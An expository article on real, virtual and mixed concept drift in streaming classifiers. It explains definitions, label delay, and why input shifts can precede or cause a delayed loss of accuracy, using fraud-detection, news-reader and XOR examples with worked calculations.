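# Real and virtual concept drift in streaming classification, and why virtual drift can come before a measurable loss of accuracy

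## How a classifier works on a data stream, and the two ways the stream can change

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model works on. Much of the research on it concerns classifiers, programs that sort each item they receive into one of a few classes, such as fraudulent or genuine for a card payment, or spam or not spam for an email. A classifier gets its rule from past examples, so the rule works only as long as new data resemble those examples. In real drift, the correct answer for a given item changes, while in virtual drift only the mix of items changes. Virtual drift can be harmless for a while, but it can also fill the stream with items that the classifier's rule never handled well.

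### Prediction first, the answer later

A data stream is an endless sequence of examples. Each example has an input x, which is a list of features such as the amount, time and country of a payment, and a label y, which is the correct class. Some streams, such as sensor readings, arrive in real time. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* that others are datasets so large that a program can only read them piece by piece. In both cases the program cannot store all the examples and go back over them.

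A streaming classifier repeats three steps, which *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls predict, diagnose and update. When an input arrives, the current model predicts its class. When the true label arrives some time later, the system compares it with the prediction. The system can then use the input and its label to update the model, or leave the model unchanged.

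The comparisons add up to a running score, the prequential error (short for "predictive sequential"), an idea that Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, trace to a 1984 paper by Dawid. Every example serves as a test before it serves as training material, so the classifier gets no credit for repeating an answer it already had. If e is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, the prequential error after n examples is

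(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

An average over the whole history responds slowly to change, though. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of its first 100,000 examples wrong and then 20% of the next 1,000. The overall average rises only from 5% to 5.15%, while the average over the latest 1,000 examples is 20%. Practitioners therefore compute the score over a sliding window of recent examples, or multiply the old counts by a fading factor α, slightly below 1, each time a new example arrives. A fading average has a memory of about 1/(1 − α) examples, so α = 0.999 gives about the same memory as a window of 1,000.

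All this assumes that the label is available when the system needs it. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, define label delay as the time between the arrival of an input and that of its label. They note that standard prequential evaluation sets this delay to zero, which deployed systems rarely achieve. A shop learns almost at once whether its forecast of food sales was right, but a lender predicting whether a borrower will go bankrupt within a year has to wait the year.

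In card fraud detection, some payments are labelled much later than others. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system, modelled on an industrial partner's, in which investigators contact the holders of the few most suspicious cards and label those payments quickly. Every other payment stays unlabelled until the customer disputes it or until enough time has passed, perhaps a month, for the bank to count it as genuine. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024), a study with the French banking group BPCE, reports that fraud labels also tend to arrive sooner than labels for genuine payments. The early labels therefore over-represent risky payments, and an error rate computed from them is a poor guide to payments in general. An error rate computed from all the labels avoids this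 bias, but with a delay of a month, today's figure describes the predictions of a month ago. In other applications, some labels never arrive. For example, a lender that turns an applicant down does not find out whether that person would have repaid.

### Real, virtual and mixed drift

Researchers call the process behind a stream a concept, and they describe it by the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of input and label. A basic rule of probability splits this into two factors:

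P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

P(x) is how common each input is. P(y|x) is the probability of each label once the input is known. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, sort drift by which factor moves. Virtual drift, which statisticians know as covariate shift, is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Real drift is a change in P(y|x). Mixed drift is both at once, and Lu and colleagues note that it occurs in many real applications. (Not everyone uses "virtual drift" in exactly this sense.)

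At first, 10% of a hypothetical bank's card payments come from abroad. Of these foreign payments, 5% are fraudulent, compared with 1% of domestic payments.

| | Payments from abroad | Fraud among payments at home | Fraud among payments from abroad | Fraud overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drift | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Virtual drift | 40% | 1% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Real drift | 10% | 1% | 17% | 2.6% |
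| Mixed drift | 40% | 1% | 17% | 7.4% |

When customers travel more, the overall fraud rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6%, even though no type of payment has become riskier. The rate rises to the same 2.6% if travel stays the same but criminals target foreign payments. A change in the share of each class, P(y), therefore doesn't by itself show which kind of drift is happening. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) notes that P(y) changes only if P(x) or P(y|x) changes.

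The two changes also differ in how soon the bank can detect them. It can count foreign payments the same afternoon, without labels. The jump from 5% to 17% doesn't appear in the inputs, so the bank can detect it only as the labels come in. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, where they explain that one can detect a change in P(x) without labels but typically needs them to detect a change in P(y|x).

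### The true boundary and the learned boundary

If each input is a point on a map, a winding curve separates the points of one class from those of the other. This curve is the true boundary, which the best possible classifier would use. The actual classifier has only a sample of points, from which it has drawn the straight line that best separates the two classes. That line is the learned boundary.

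A classifier learns a boundary between classes from a training sample. The learned boundary may follow the true one closely where most of the training examples lie, but depart from it where there were few. The classifier mislabels every input that falls between the two boundaries. If 1% of inputs fall there, these errors lower accuracy by one percentage point, which is easy to miss. In virtual drift, the distribution of inputs changes while the true boundary stays the same. If the share of inputs between the two boundaries rises to 15%, the error from this source also rises to 15%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. In real drift, the true boundary itself moves, so the classifier mislabels some inputs that it used to label correctly.

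Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, explain that only real drift affects the true boundary, but either kind can make the learned boundary unsuitable. They plotted how two kinds of classifier behaved on an artificial three-class stream in which abrupt virtual drift brought in inputs from new regions. The first, which chose among simple probabilistic classifiers, turned out to have misplaced the boundary of one class and had to unlearn part of it. The second, which represented each class as a set of bell-shaped clusters, lacked clusters for the new regions but had nothing to unlearn except a few clusters it had fitted to noise. The harm from a virtual drift therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the drift.

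Virtual drift can also happen within a region the old data already covered, as in the southward drift on the map. Cossu and colleagues call it "zoom-in" when the stream concentrates on a region that the old data covered only thinly, so the model had learned only a rough version of the boundary there.

Virtual drift moves neither the model's decision boundary nor the true boundary between the classes. Whether it needs handling depends on how much the two boundaries differ in the regions the inputs are moving into. Awad and Sengar write that virtual drift does not affect the model's decision boundary and so may not need handling, but an unchanged boundary can still misclassify inputs where it differs from the true one.

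Real drift does not always move the true boundary. In the bank example, fraud among foreign payments rose from 5% to 17%, which is a change in P(y|x). But "genuine" is still the better guess for such a payment if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the best possible classifier would keep giving the same answers and be wrong more often.

### The news reader who buys a house

Gama and colleagues illustrate the kinds of drift with a person who reads property news online. A classifier labels the articles as relevant or not relevant. The reader is looking for a new apartment, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not.

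Then a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes. The reader's interests have not changed, so every article has the label it would have had before. Gama and colleagues class this as a drift in the prior probabilities of the classes, P(y). By the point that Webb and colleagues make, something else must have moved too, and here it is P(x), the mix of articles. The crisis is virtual drift. (This relies on the topic of an article settling whether it is relevant. Where the classes overlap, so that the same input can carry either label, a change in how common the classes are will usually alter P(y|x) as well.)

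A change in the mix of articles can raise or lower the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the classifier misjudges 2% of the articles on dwelling houses and 20% of those on holiday homes. When the stream is half and half, its error is 11%. When the crisis makes the stream 80% dwelling houses, the error falls to 5.6%, and the classifier appears to have improved although it hasn't changed. A shift towards holiday homes would have made it look worse. Prati and de Faria warn that an alarm tied to the error rate can therefore go off when only the proportions of the classes have changed.

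Alternatively, the reader buys a house and starts planning holidays. Articles on holiday homes are now relevant, and those on dwelling houses are not. P(y|x) has flipped while P(x) has stayed the same. This is real drift, and a monitor that checked only the articles would detect no change, even though the classifier was getting most of them wrong. If the purchase and the crisis happen in the same month, the drift is mixed.

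### How drift unfolds, and how classifiers keep up

Either factor can change at any pace. Abrupt drift is a sudden switch, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently. Incremental drift passes through many small stages, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new concepts alternate for a time, as when a reader becomes interested in articles about holiday homes but keeps going back to those about dwelling houses. In recurring drift, a concept that had disappeared returns, as happens in fashion.

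There are two broad ways to keep a classifier current. A passive learner updates whether or not anything has changed. It may learn from each labelled example as it arrives, or retrain at intervals on the latest few thousand. Gama and colleagues call such methods blind and say their main weakness is that they forget at a constant speed, which is too slow just after a change and needlessly fast when the data is stable. An active learner updates when a drift detector signals a change. The detector may track the classifier's mistakes, which requires labels, or compare new inputs with old ones, which does not. An active learner can react strongly to a sudden change, but it depends on the detector being right. The usual response to a detected change is to train a new classifier from scratch. Oliveira and colleagues point out that after virtual drift, this discards what the old classifier had learned,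 much of which is still valid.

Label delay hampers both passive and active learners. If labels take a month to arrive, a passive learner spends the first month after a change retraining almost entirely on examples from before it. An active learner that relies on mistakes to detect the change has to wait just as long. Cerqueira and colleagues judge monitoring performance impractical when the delay is considerable, which is why some detectors track the inputs or predictions instead. Using them assumes that a change in the inputs or predictions is a sign that accuracy may soon fall. On the map, this assumption holds when the dots move towards the strip but fails when they move away from it.

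The operator of such a classifier has to ask, in this order, whether something has changed, which part of P(x, y) changed, whether accuracy will suffer, and what to do about it. Lu and colleagues divide the research along similar lines, into detecting drift, understanding when, how and where it occurs, and adapting to it. The answers become available at different times. The bank knows today that foreign payments have quadrupled, but it won't know for a month whether they have also become riskier. In the meantime, it has to decide whether to leave the classifier alone.

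## The competing definitions of virtual drift

Whether virtual drift can lower accuracy depends partly on the definition. Some researchers use the term only for changes that require updating the model, and others only for changes that don't affect the model. Most papers now use it for a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged, which may or may not lower accuracy. The confusion began with the original definition, which combined two causes that the current one separates.

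### A change in the model but not in the world

*Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (Widmer and Kubat, 1993) gave the original definition. It defines real drift as a change in the world, such as in what people call a "fancy skirt" or "left-wing policy", and virtual drift as a change in the computer's model of the world while the world stays the same. It gives two causes of virtual drift. The data may lack a feature that the label depends on, perhaps because nobody thought it relevant or because it costs too much to measure. Or the training examples may arrive in a skewed order, so that the program sees only some kinds of example for a long time.

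Their illustration is a robot that moves through a foreign world, learning rules for survival. The rules differ slightly from place to place (growing a palm tree takes one technique in Africa and another on the Arctic Circle), and the robot isn't told how many such places there are or when it has entered a new one. It detects the change when a rule that used to work stops working. Their program, FLORA3, handled real and virtual drift in the same way. It learned from a window of recent examples, and one of its rules shrank the window by 20% if accuracy over the last 20 examples was below 70% and falling, provided the program had other hypotheses to try. A program like this detects virtual drift mainly through its own errors, so it mostly detects the virtual drift that lowers accuracy.

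### What a missing feature does

Under today's definition, a skewed order of examples still counts as virtual drift because it changes P(x), but a missing feature can cause real drift by changing P(y|x).

Suppose a program predicts whether a newly planted palm will survive (y = 1) from the soil and the watering, which together make up the input x. The records leave out the climate, z, which is 1 at a warm site and 0 at a cold one. Whatever the soil and watering, a palm survives with probability 0.9 at a warm site and 0.1 at a cold one, and these two figures never change. The program can't tell the sites apart, so the survival rate in its data is an average over both climates:

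P(y=1|x) = P(y=1|x, z=1) P(z=1|x) + P(y=1|x, z=0) P(z=0|x).

If half the sites are warm, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50. If growers then move south and 90% of the sites are warm, it gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The drift is virtual if the recorded inputs include climate, because only the mix of inputs has changed. If they include only soil and watering, the drift is real, because P(y=1|x) has risen from 0.50 to 0.82, even though no palm has become hardier. In that case, if the mix of soils and watering has not changed, comparing old and new recorded inputs would show no difference.

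The missing feature also affects accuracy. A program given the climate would predict survival at warm sites and death at cold ones, and would be right 90% of the time both before and after the move. Without the climate, no rule can be right more than 50% of the time before the move. After the move, a program that always predicted death would drop to 18%, while one that always predicted survival would rise to 82%.

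Whether a drift is real or virtual therefore depends on which features the data includes. An operator who finds real drift can't conclude that the world now works differently, because the cause may be a change in a feature that nobody recorded. If that feature were recorded, the same change could count as virtual drift, which a classifier might handle without relearning anything.

### Definitions that settle the question of harm

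In *Dynamic Integration of Classifiers for Tracking Concept Drift in Antibiotic Resistance Data*, Tsymbal, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2005) used classifiers to predict whether a bacterium was sensitive to an antibiotic, based on 4,430 laboratory tests from meningitis cases at a Russian neurosurgery institute. The correct answer changes as bacteria develop resistance. But even if the correct answers stay the same, the mix of cases may change so much that the model's error is no longer acceptable. Tsymbal and colleagues call the resulting need to change the model virtual drift. They add that the kind of drift does not matter in practice, since the model has to change either way.

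That conclusion is true by their definition. If the mix of cases changes and the error stays acceptable, the model doesn't need to change, so the change in the mix doesn't count as virtual drift. Nobody could then ask whether a given virtual drift will hurt accuracy.

The survey by Gama and colleagues lists several competing definitions. It describes a 2004 report by Tsymbal as defining virtual drift as a change in the data distribution that leads to changes in the decision boundary. This makes sense if the boundary is the learned one, which has to be redrawn. If it were the true boundary, the definition would contradict the 2005 paper, in which the target concept can stay the same. The survey also cites Delany and colleagues (2005), who define virtual drift as drift that does not affect the target concept. That definition does not specify how the drift affects the classifier. Some later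 writers call a drift virtual only if it has no impact on the model. This makes virtual drift harmless by definition and excludes drift that hurts the model without changing the target concept.

Gama and colleagues define virtual drift as a change in P(x). Their list of drift types also requires P(y|x) to stay the same, but they omit this condition when they state how they will use the term. Without the condition, every mixed drift is also a virtual drift.

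Another definition appears in *Learning under Concept Drift: an Overview* (Žliobaitė, 2010), where virtual drift is a change in p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, whether or not P(y|x) also changes. Under this definition, a drift can be both real and virtual. Žliobaitė dropped the distinction, arguing that it is not essential in practice because P(y|x) depends on p(x|y) through Bayes' rule.

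The argument is reasonable if labels arrive promptly and the operator would retrain in the same way whatever had changed. It's weaker if labels take a month, because then the operator can see a change in P(x) long before a change in P(y|x). The survey by Gama and colleagues, of which Žliobaitė is the second author, keeps the distinction, and one of its two criteria for describing any change is whether it is visible without the true labels. Wang, Minku and Yao (2017), in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, give another reason to keep the distinction. Like Oliveira and colleagues, they object to discarding the old classifier after virtual drift and prefer calibrating it to retraining it.

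### Thinly covered regions and new ones

Cossu and colleagues divide virtual drift by where the new inputs fall. Suppose a bank trained its classifier on 10,000 payments, of which 50 were large transfers to one particular country. If such transfers grow from 0.5% to 40% of the stream, they call the drift zoom-in, and the classifier has learned about these transfers from only those 50 examples.

If the training data had contained no such transfers, Cossu and colleagues would call the drift expansionary, because the inputs would have moved into a region that the old data did not cover. Expansionary drift is "pure" if all the new inputs come from the new region. Otherwise the stream mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and if the boundary also changes in the familiar region, the drift is both virtual and real.

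The two cases call for different remedies. In the zoom-in case, the bank could retrain on its old data and count each of the 50 transfers 80 times as heavily, since 40% is 80 times 0.5%. In the expansionary case, the old data has no examples from the new region to count more heavily, so the classifier can only extend its existing rule there. Cossu and colleagues expect it to perform badly in that region, but it may not, because the true boundary may happen to continue in the direction the classifier has learned.

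Their definition of virtual drift is narrower than the usual one because it requires the change in P(x) to expose the model to new input space, either an unseen region or an extension of a known one. In the news reader example, the share of articles on dwelling houses rose from half to 80%. If the classifier had already seen plenty of both kinds of article, this change is virtual drift in the usual sense but not in theirs. They also say that virtual drift requires the model to update, which brings their definition close to that of Tsymbal and colleagues.

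Cossu and colleagues' definition is more permissive in another respect: a virtual drift may introduce new classes, as long as every earlier input keeps its class. They concede that new inputs or new classes may in theory change P(y|x). Their criterion is whether the new data contradict what the model has learned or only add to it.

### Inputs that occur at only one time

Expansionary drift also causes a problem for the usual definition. Suppose the bank starts to accept payments from a phone app, and 8% of them turn out to be fraudulent. Before the app existed, P(y|x) was undefined for these payments, because it equals P(x, y) divided by P(x) and both were zero. We therefore can't say whether P(y|x) has changed, since there is no earlier fraud rate to compare with the 8%.

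Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, point out that a difference in P(y|x) between two times means something only if x can occur at both. Their solution is to treat time as a random variable, T. Imagine drawing one example at random from the whole stream and noting its input X, its label Y and its date T. The stream has no real drift if Y and T are independent given X:

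Y ⊥ T | X.

There is no real drift if someone who already knows the input X learns nothing more about the label from the date T. There is no virtual drift if X and T are independent. Hinder and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of inputs and labels is free of drift exactly when both conditions hold.

They also define a quantity that is above zero when there is real drift. Take any bounded function f of an input and its label, and compute

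E[ Var( E[f(X, Y) | X, T] | X ) ].

Read from the inside out, this expression averages f for each input at each time, measures how much that average varies over time, and averages that variation over all inputs. If the result is zero for every possible f, the stream has no real drift.

In the bank's real drift, fraud among foreign payments rose from 5% to 17%. Here f is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment, the only feature is whether a payment is foreign, and half the examples come from before the change. The average of f for a foreign payment is 0.05 before the change and 0.17 after. Both are 0.06 from their midpoint, so the variance is 0.0036. The fraud rate for domestic payments stays at 1%, so their variance is zero. Foreign payments make up 10% of the stream, so the average variance over all payments is 0.00036. The drift is real because this is above zero. If customers only travel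 more, both fraud rates stay the same and the result is zero.

The app payments add nothing to this sum either. They all come from after the launch, so there is no earlier average to compare theirs with. They therefore count as virtual drift, but only by convention, and the old classifier may be wrong about most of them.

Hinder and colleagues define virtual drift as any change in P(x), even if P(y|x) changes too. Most authors use the term only when P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not, which Hinder and colleagues call "virtual drift only". They also prove in the same paper that no single detector can find real drift in every stream.

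### Changes in the proportions of the classes

A change in P(y), the share of each class, is harder to categorize. Wang and colleagues list it as one of three basic types of drift and count it as virtual. They describe this type as leaving both p(x|y) and P(y|x) unchanged. Their example is a smart building whose sensors develop faults more often as damage gets worse.

Bayes' rule shows that this is possible only in a special case. For two classes, it gives the odds of a fault as

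P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(y=1) / P(y=0)] × [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)].

If P(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed, only the first factor on the right changes, so the odds change for every reading that both faulty and healthy sensors can produce.

Suppose a reading is four times as common among faulty sensors as among healthy ones. When 10% of sensors are faulty, the odds of a fault given this reading are 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 0.31, so "healthy" is the better guess. When half are faulty, the odds are 4 and the probability is 0.80. The better guess is now "faulty", so the true boundary has moved. Wang and colleagues' description fits only if the classes never overlap, because the probability of a fault given any reading is then 0 or 1, whatever share of sensors is faulty.

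The class shares can also change while P(y|x) stays the same, but if the classes overlap, p(x|y) must change too. For example, when the bank's customers travelled more, the share of frauds that came from abroad rose from 36% to 77%.

A change in class proportions is not a separate kind of drift, which matters to researchers who build artificial streams. They can easily change the proportions by deleting some examples of one class, but Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) warn in *Real vs. Virtual Drift* that choosing examples by label typically changes the mix of inputs as well, because inputs and labels are correlated. Where the classes overlap, it usually changes P(y|x) too, which results in mixed drift.

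### The definition used from here on

From here on, virtual drift means a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same for every input that occurs both before and after the change. The input x consists of the features that the classifier receives, so if a hidden feature changes P(y|x), the drift is real. The appearance of inputs that occur only after the change counts as virtual drift.

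## Why accuracy can hold steady under virtual drift and fall later

*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) describes virtual drift as a change in the data that is "not yet related to the loss of model performance". Whether a loss follows, and how soon, depends on how many of the new inputs are of a kind the classifier often misclassifies.

### The error of a fixed classifier

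Let h be the classifier and e(x) the probability that it mislabels an input x. This probability depends only on the label h assigns to x and on P(y|x), and virtual drift changes neither. If h labels a certain type of payment genuine and 5% of such payments are fraudulent, it mislabels 5% of them however common they become.

The overall error is the average of e(x) over the inputs in the stream. It is ∫ e(x) P_old(x) dx before the drift and ∫ e(x) P_new(x) dx after it, so

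change in error = ∫ e(x) [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] dx.

The bracketed term is positive for inputs that have become more common and negative for those that have become rarer, and it sums to zero over all inputs. If e(x) were the same everywhere, the positive and negative contributions would cancel, and virtual drift could not affect accuracy.

The same quantity can take another form, using the importance weight w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x), which is how many times more common an input is now than in the old data. Multiplying by w(x) turns an average over the old inputs into an average over the new ones, a step that *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls a classic trick. The new error is therefore the old-data average of w(x)e(x). Since w(x) itself averages 1 over the old data,

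change in error = E_old[w(x) e(x)] − E_old[w(x)] E_old[e(x)] = Cov_old(w(x), e(x)).

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for drift in general, where the weight may depend on the label as well as the input. Under virtual drift the weight depends on the input alone, so the covariance is positive, and the error rises, only if the inputs that have become more common tend to be those the classifier gets wrong more often.

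The covariance form holds only if every input that occurs now had some chance of occurring before. Otherwise w(x) involves division by zero. The integral still holds for entirely new inputs, but the old data cannot be used to estimate e(x) for them.

There is also a limit to how much damage a virtual drift can do. The total variation distance,

TV = ½ ∫ |P_new(x) − P_old(x)| dx,

is the smallest share of the inputs that would have to move to turn the old mix into the new one. A move can at worst take an input from a place where the classifier is always right to one where it is always wrong, so the error can't rise by more than TV. (Nguyen and colleagues print a bound twice as large, which is correct but looser than it needs to be.) The bound becomes tighter if we multiply TV by the difference between the highest and lowest values of e(x). Even then it is only a ceiling, and many drifts stay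 far below it.

### A bank with one weak group

Suppose a bank's card payments fall into three groups. Group A makes up 60% of payments, B 39% and C 1%. The classifier mislabels 2% of the payments in A, 2% in B and 30% in C. Its overall error rate is 0.60 × 2% + 0.39 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%.

| | A | B | C | Share of payments that moved (TV) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 60% | 39% | 1% | | 2.28% |
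| Half of A moves to B | 30% | 69% | 1% | 30% | 2.28% |
| C grows to 3% | 58% | 39% | 3% | 2% | 2.84% |
| C grows to 20% | 41% | 39% | 20% | 19% | 7.60% |

The largest of the three drifts doesn't change the error, because the classifier is equally accurate on A and B. The two drifts that increase C's share raise the error by exactly the tighter upper bound. For the last drift, that bound is 19% × (30% − 2%) = 5.32 percentage points, and the error rises from 2.28% to 7.60%.

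The classifier was already weak on group C before the drift. If the bank had tested it on 10,000 payments from that period, it would have expected about 228 mistakes, 30 of them among the 100 payments in group C. The bank could not have seen this 30% error rate in the overall accuracy of 97.7%. It would have had to calculate the error for each group separately. The later rise in overall error from 2.28% to 2.84% is a real loss of accuracy, but the bank would need thousands of labelled payments to distinguish it from chance.

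*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a way to measure how much of the rise to 7.60% comes from payments that were rare in the old data. It splits a model's change in loss using a "shared" distribution, proportional to P_old(x)P_new(x) / [P_old(x) + P_new(x)], which gives weight to an input only if it is reasonably common in both the old and the new data. The first part is the change from the old inputs to the shared ones, the second is the effect of any change in P(y|x) on the shared inputs, and the third is the change from the shared inputs to the new ones. Under virtual drift the second part is zero. In the bank's case, C makes up about 2.1% of the shared distribution, and the error on that distribution is 2.6%. The first part, which reflects hard inputs that were already familiar, is therefore only 0.3 points. The other 5.0 points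 come from payments that are common now and were rare before.

In real data, too, the size of a drift doesn't always match its effect on accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues studied TabPFN and TabICL, two pretrained classifiers for tabular data, on 14 datasets, each divided into an "old" and a "new" part. On four datasets, a standard test for comparing two sets of inputs distinguished new batches from old ones perfectly, but accuracy barely moved. When hospital records changed from emergency to planned admissions, for example, accuracy rose by 2.3 points. When a Portuguese bank's sales calls changed from the summer of 2008 to the autumn, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. At the other extreme, a classifier of forest types lost 83.5 points when the data moved to different elevations. These are natural divisions of real data, so P(y|x) may also have changed in some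 of them, but the results suggest that one can't infer the loss of accuracy from the size of the change in the inputs.

### How a good classifier comes to have weak spots

The simplest reason for a group like C is a shortage of examples, as in what Cossu and colleagues call zoom-in drift. But more examples of the old kind wouldn't always help, because several rules may fit the old data equally well.

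*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives a nearly minimal example. The inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the learner can choose between two rules. One answers "yes" if x is at least 2, the other only if x equals 2. At first the stream contains only x = 1, whose correct answer is "no", and x = 2, whose correct answer is "yes". Both rules classify both points correctly. (The paper prints the second rule as "x is not 2", a slip, since that rule would get both points wrong.) Then x = 3, whose correct answer is "yes", starts to make up a third of the stream. The first rule still makes no errors, but the second now has an error of one third.

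No amount of old data could have shown which rule to pick. If the learner picked the second, its accuracy would stay at 100% as long as 3 did not appear, and a larger test set drawn from the old data would have given the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in large models. When many models do equally well on test data that resemble the training data, and the training procedure uses only that score to choose among them, the choice is arbitrary. The models can still behave very differently once deployed.

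A classifier can also have weak spots because its learning method can't represent the true boundary. Hinder and colleagues illustrate this with the XOR pattern. Each input is a point in a square centred on zero, and its label is positive if its two coordinates have the same sign and negative if they don't. At first all the points lie in the left half of the square, where those below the horizontal axis are positive and those above it are negative. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight line, separates them perfectly. Then the stream moves to the right half. P(y|x) hasn't changed anywhere, but in this half the points above the axis are positive and those below it are negative, so the classifier gets every point wrong.

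This loss is immediate, and it is the largest the bound allows, because every input has moved and is now misclassified. The pattern can also produce a slow loss. Suppose 1% of the old points had been on the right. To classify them correctly, a linear classifier would have had to move its line and misclassify more points on the left, so the best line left them misclassified, with an error of 1%. If the share on the right then grows to 5% and later to 50%, that classifier's error grows by the same amount. More training data from the old mix wouldn't have changed the line, because it was already the best one for that mix.

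Finally, some inputs are hard for any classifier. If fraudulent and genuine payments in some group look almost alike, even the best possible classifier will mislabel many of them. Accuracy falls as such payments become more common, even if the classifier can't be improved. Suppose the best possible classifier would mislabel 25% of group C, while the bank's classifier mislabels 30%. When C has grown to 20% of the stream, matching the best possible classifier on C would lower the overall error rate by only one percentage point, from 7.60% to 6.60%.

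A rise in error is therefore not in itself a reason to retrain. Hinder and colleagues prove that the old model's loss rises exactly when retraining would help, provided that the best loss any model in the class can achieve is the same before and after the drift, and that the learning method finds the best model given enough data. The XOR example meets the first condition because a line can classify either half perfectly, but the example of payments that look alike does not. Real drift can also break this condition. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) gives an example in which labels become noisier while the best boundary stays the same, so an update could make the model worse even though the detector correctly reported drift.

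### When one model could have served both periods

In the three-point case, one of the two available rules was good both before and after the drift, but in the XOR case no straight line was good at both times. Hinder and colleagues define two kinds of model drift that capture this difference. A stream has strong model drift between two periods if every model in the class does worse than the best one available, by more than some fixed margin, in at least one of the periods. It has weak model drift if some model that was as good as any in the first period does worse than the best one by such a margin in the second. The three-point case has weak but not strong model drift, while the XOR case has strong model drift for linear classifiers.

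Strong drift always implies weak drift. Hinder and colleagues show that weak drift also implies strong drift if the loss is bounded and the old data single out one best model. So if that model later performs badly, the operator wasn't unlucky in choosing it, because no other model in that class would have done well in both periods.

Their main theorem connects this to the two kinds of drift. It covers classifiers that give a probability for one of two classes, such as a 5% chance of fraud, and are scored by the squared difference between that probability and the actual label, 0 or 1. The model class must also be "universal", meaning flexible enough to come as close as one likes to any continuous function of the input (strictly, any that is zero outside a bounded region). Under these conditions, a stream has strong model drift if and only if it has real drift, so virtual drift alone never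 rules out a single model that is good at both times.

The reason lies in what the squared score rewards. If the true probability of fraud for an input is q and the classifier answers p, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the classifier, so the best answer is p = q. Under virtual drift q is the same function of x throughout, and a model that comes close to it everywhere is close to the best in both periods, whatever the mix of inputs. In real drift q changes for some inputs. For the foreign payments whose fraud rate rose from 5% to 17%, the best answer is 0.05 before the change and 0.17 after it, and no single answer is best both times. Even the compromise of 0.11 falls short in both periods. (In the paper's appendix, the proof says "virtual" in places where the theorem says "real", which is a slip.)

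The squared score in the theorem is more sensitive to real drift than an error rate would be. The rise from 5% to 17% may not change whether "fraud" or "genuine" is the better guess, but it affects the squared score because that score is calculated from the predicted probability.

Hinder and colleagues conclude that virtual drift can't cause strong model drift in nearest neighbours (which copy the labels of the most similar past examples), decision trees or RBF networks (which add up bell-shaped functions), so the old training data need not be discarded. Virtual drift can cause strong model drift in linear regression and support vector machines, and the operator may then have to discard the old data. The proof that it can uses the XOR pattern, so among support vector machines it applies to those that draw straight boundaries.

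The flexible methods must also be allowed to become complex enough to fit the pattern. A decision tree with a single split can use just one of the two coordinates, and it does no better on the XOR pattern than a line. A tree with two levels of splits can represent the whole pattern.

Trees and nearest neighbours can still lose accuracy under virtual drift. The corollary shows only that a model good at both times exists, and the bank's tree may be a different one. If a tree that can grow to any size is trained only on the left half of the XOR square, one split on the vertical coordinate classifies every training point correctly, so training adds no more splits. When the points move to the right half, the tree misclassifies all of them, just as the line does. Nearest neighbours does just as badly, because for almost any point on the right the most similar old example has the opposite label.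 In the experiments by Hinder and colleagues, virtual drift also lowered the accuracy of the flexible methods.

The methods differ in how they can adapt afterwards. Given labelled points from the right half, the tree adds a split and keeps everything it learned on the left. The linear classifier can learn the right half properly only by dropping what it learned on the left. The corollary is therefore useful for deciding what to do with old training data. An operator who wants to know whether accuracy is about to fall still needs to know where the inputs are moving and how well the current classifier performs there.

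### No loss, an immediate loss or a later one

Virtual drift doesn't reduce a fixed classifier's accuracy if the inputs only move between regions where e(x) is the same, as from group A to group B, or to regions where it is lower. Even a very large drift can meet this condition, as can a drift to inputs that the old data never contained, if the learned boundary happens to be correct for them too. A classifier with no regions of higher error would lose no accuracy under any virtual drift, but outside artificial examples nobody can check e(x) for inputs that haven't occurred.

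Accuracy falls immediately if the drift is abrupt and many of the new inputs land where the learned boundary is already wrong. This could happen when a new payment app brings in customers unlike the old ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulates such a loss with a linear classifier that has high accuracy on the original data but fails on the new data, although P(y|x) is the same for both. The loss was large enough for the paper's method to detect it from a few labelled examples.

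Virtual drift causes a delayed loss of accuracy only if the classifier is inaccurate in a region that few or none of the old inputs came from, and stays inaccurate there during the time the drift takes to bring many inputs into it. A classifier that keeps learning from the stream may improve in that region before most of the inputs arrive, although it may also lose accuracy in other regions as it does so.

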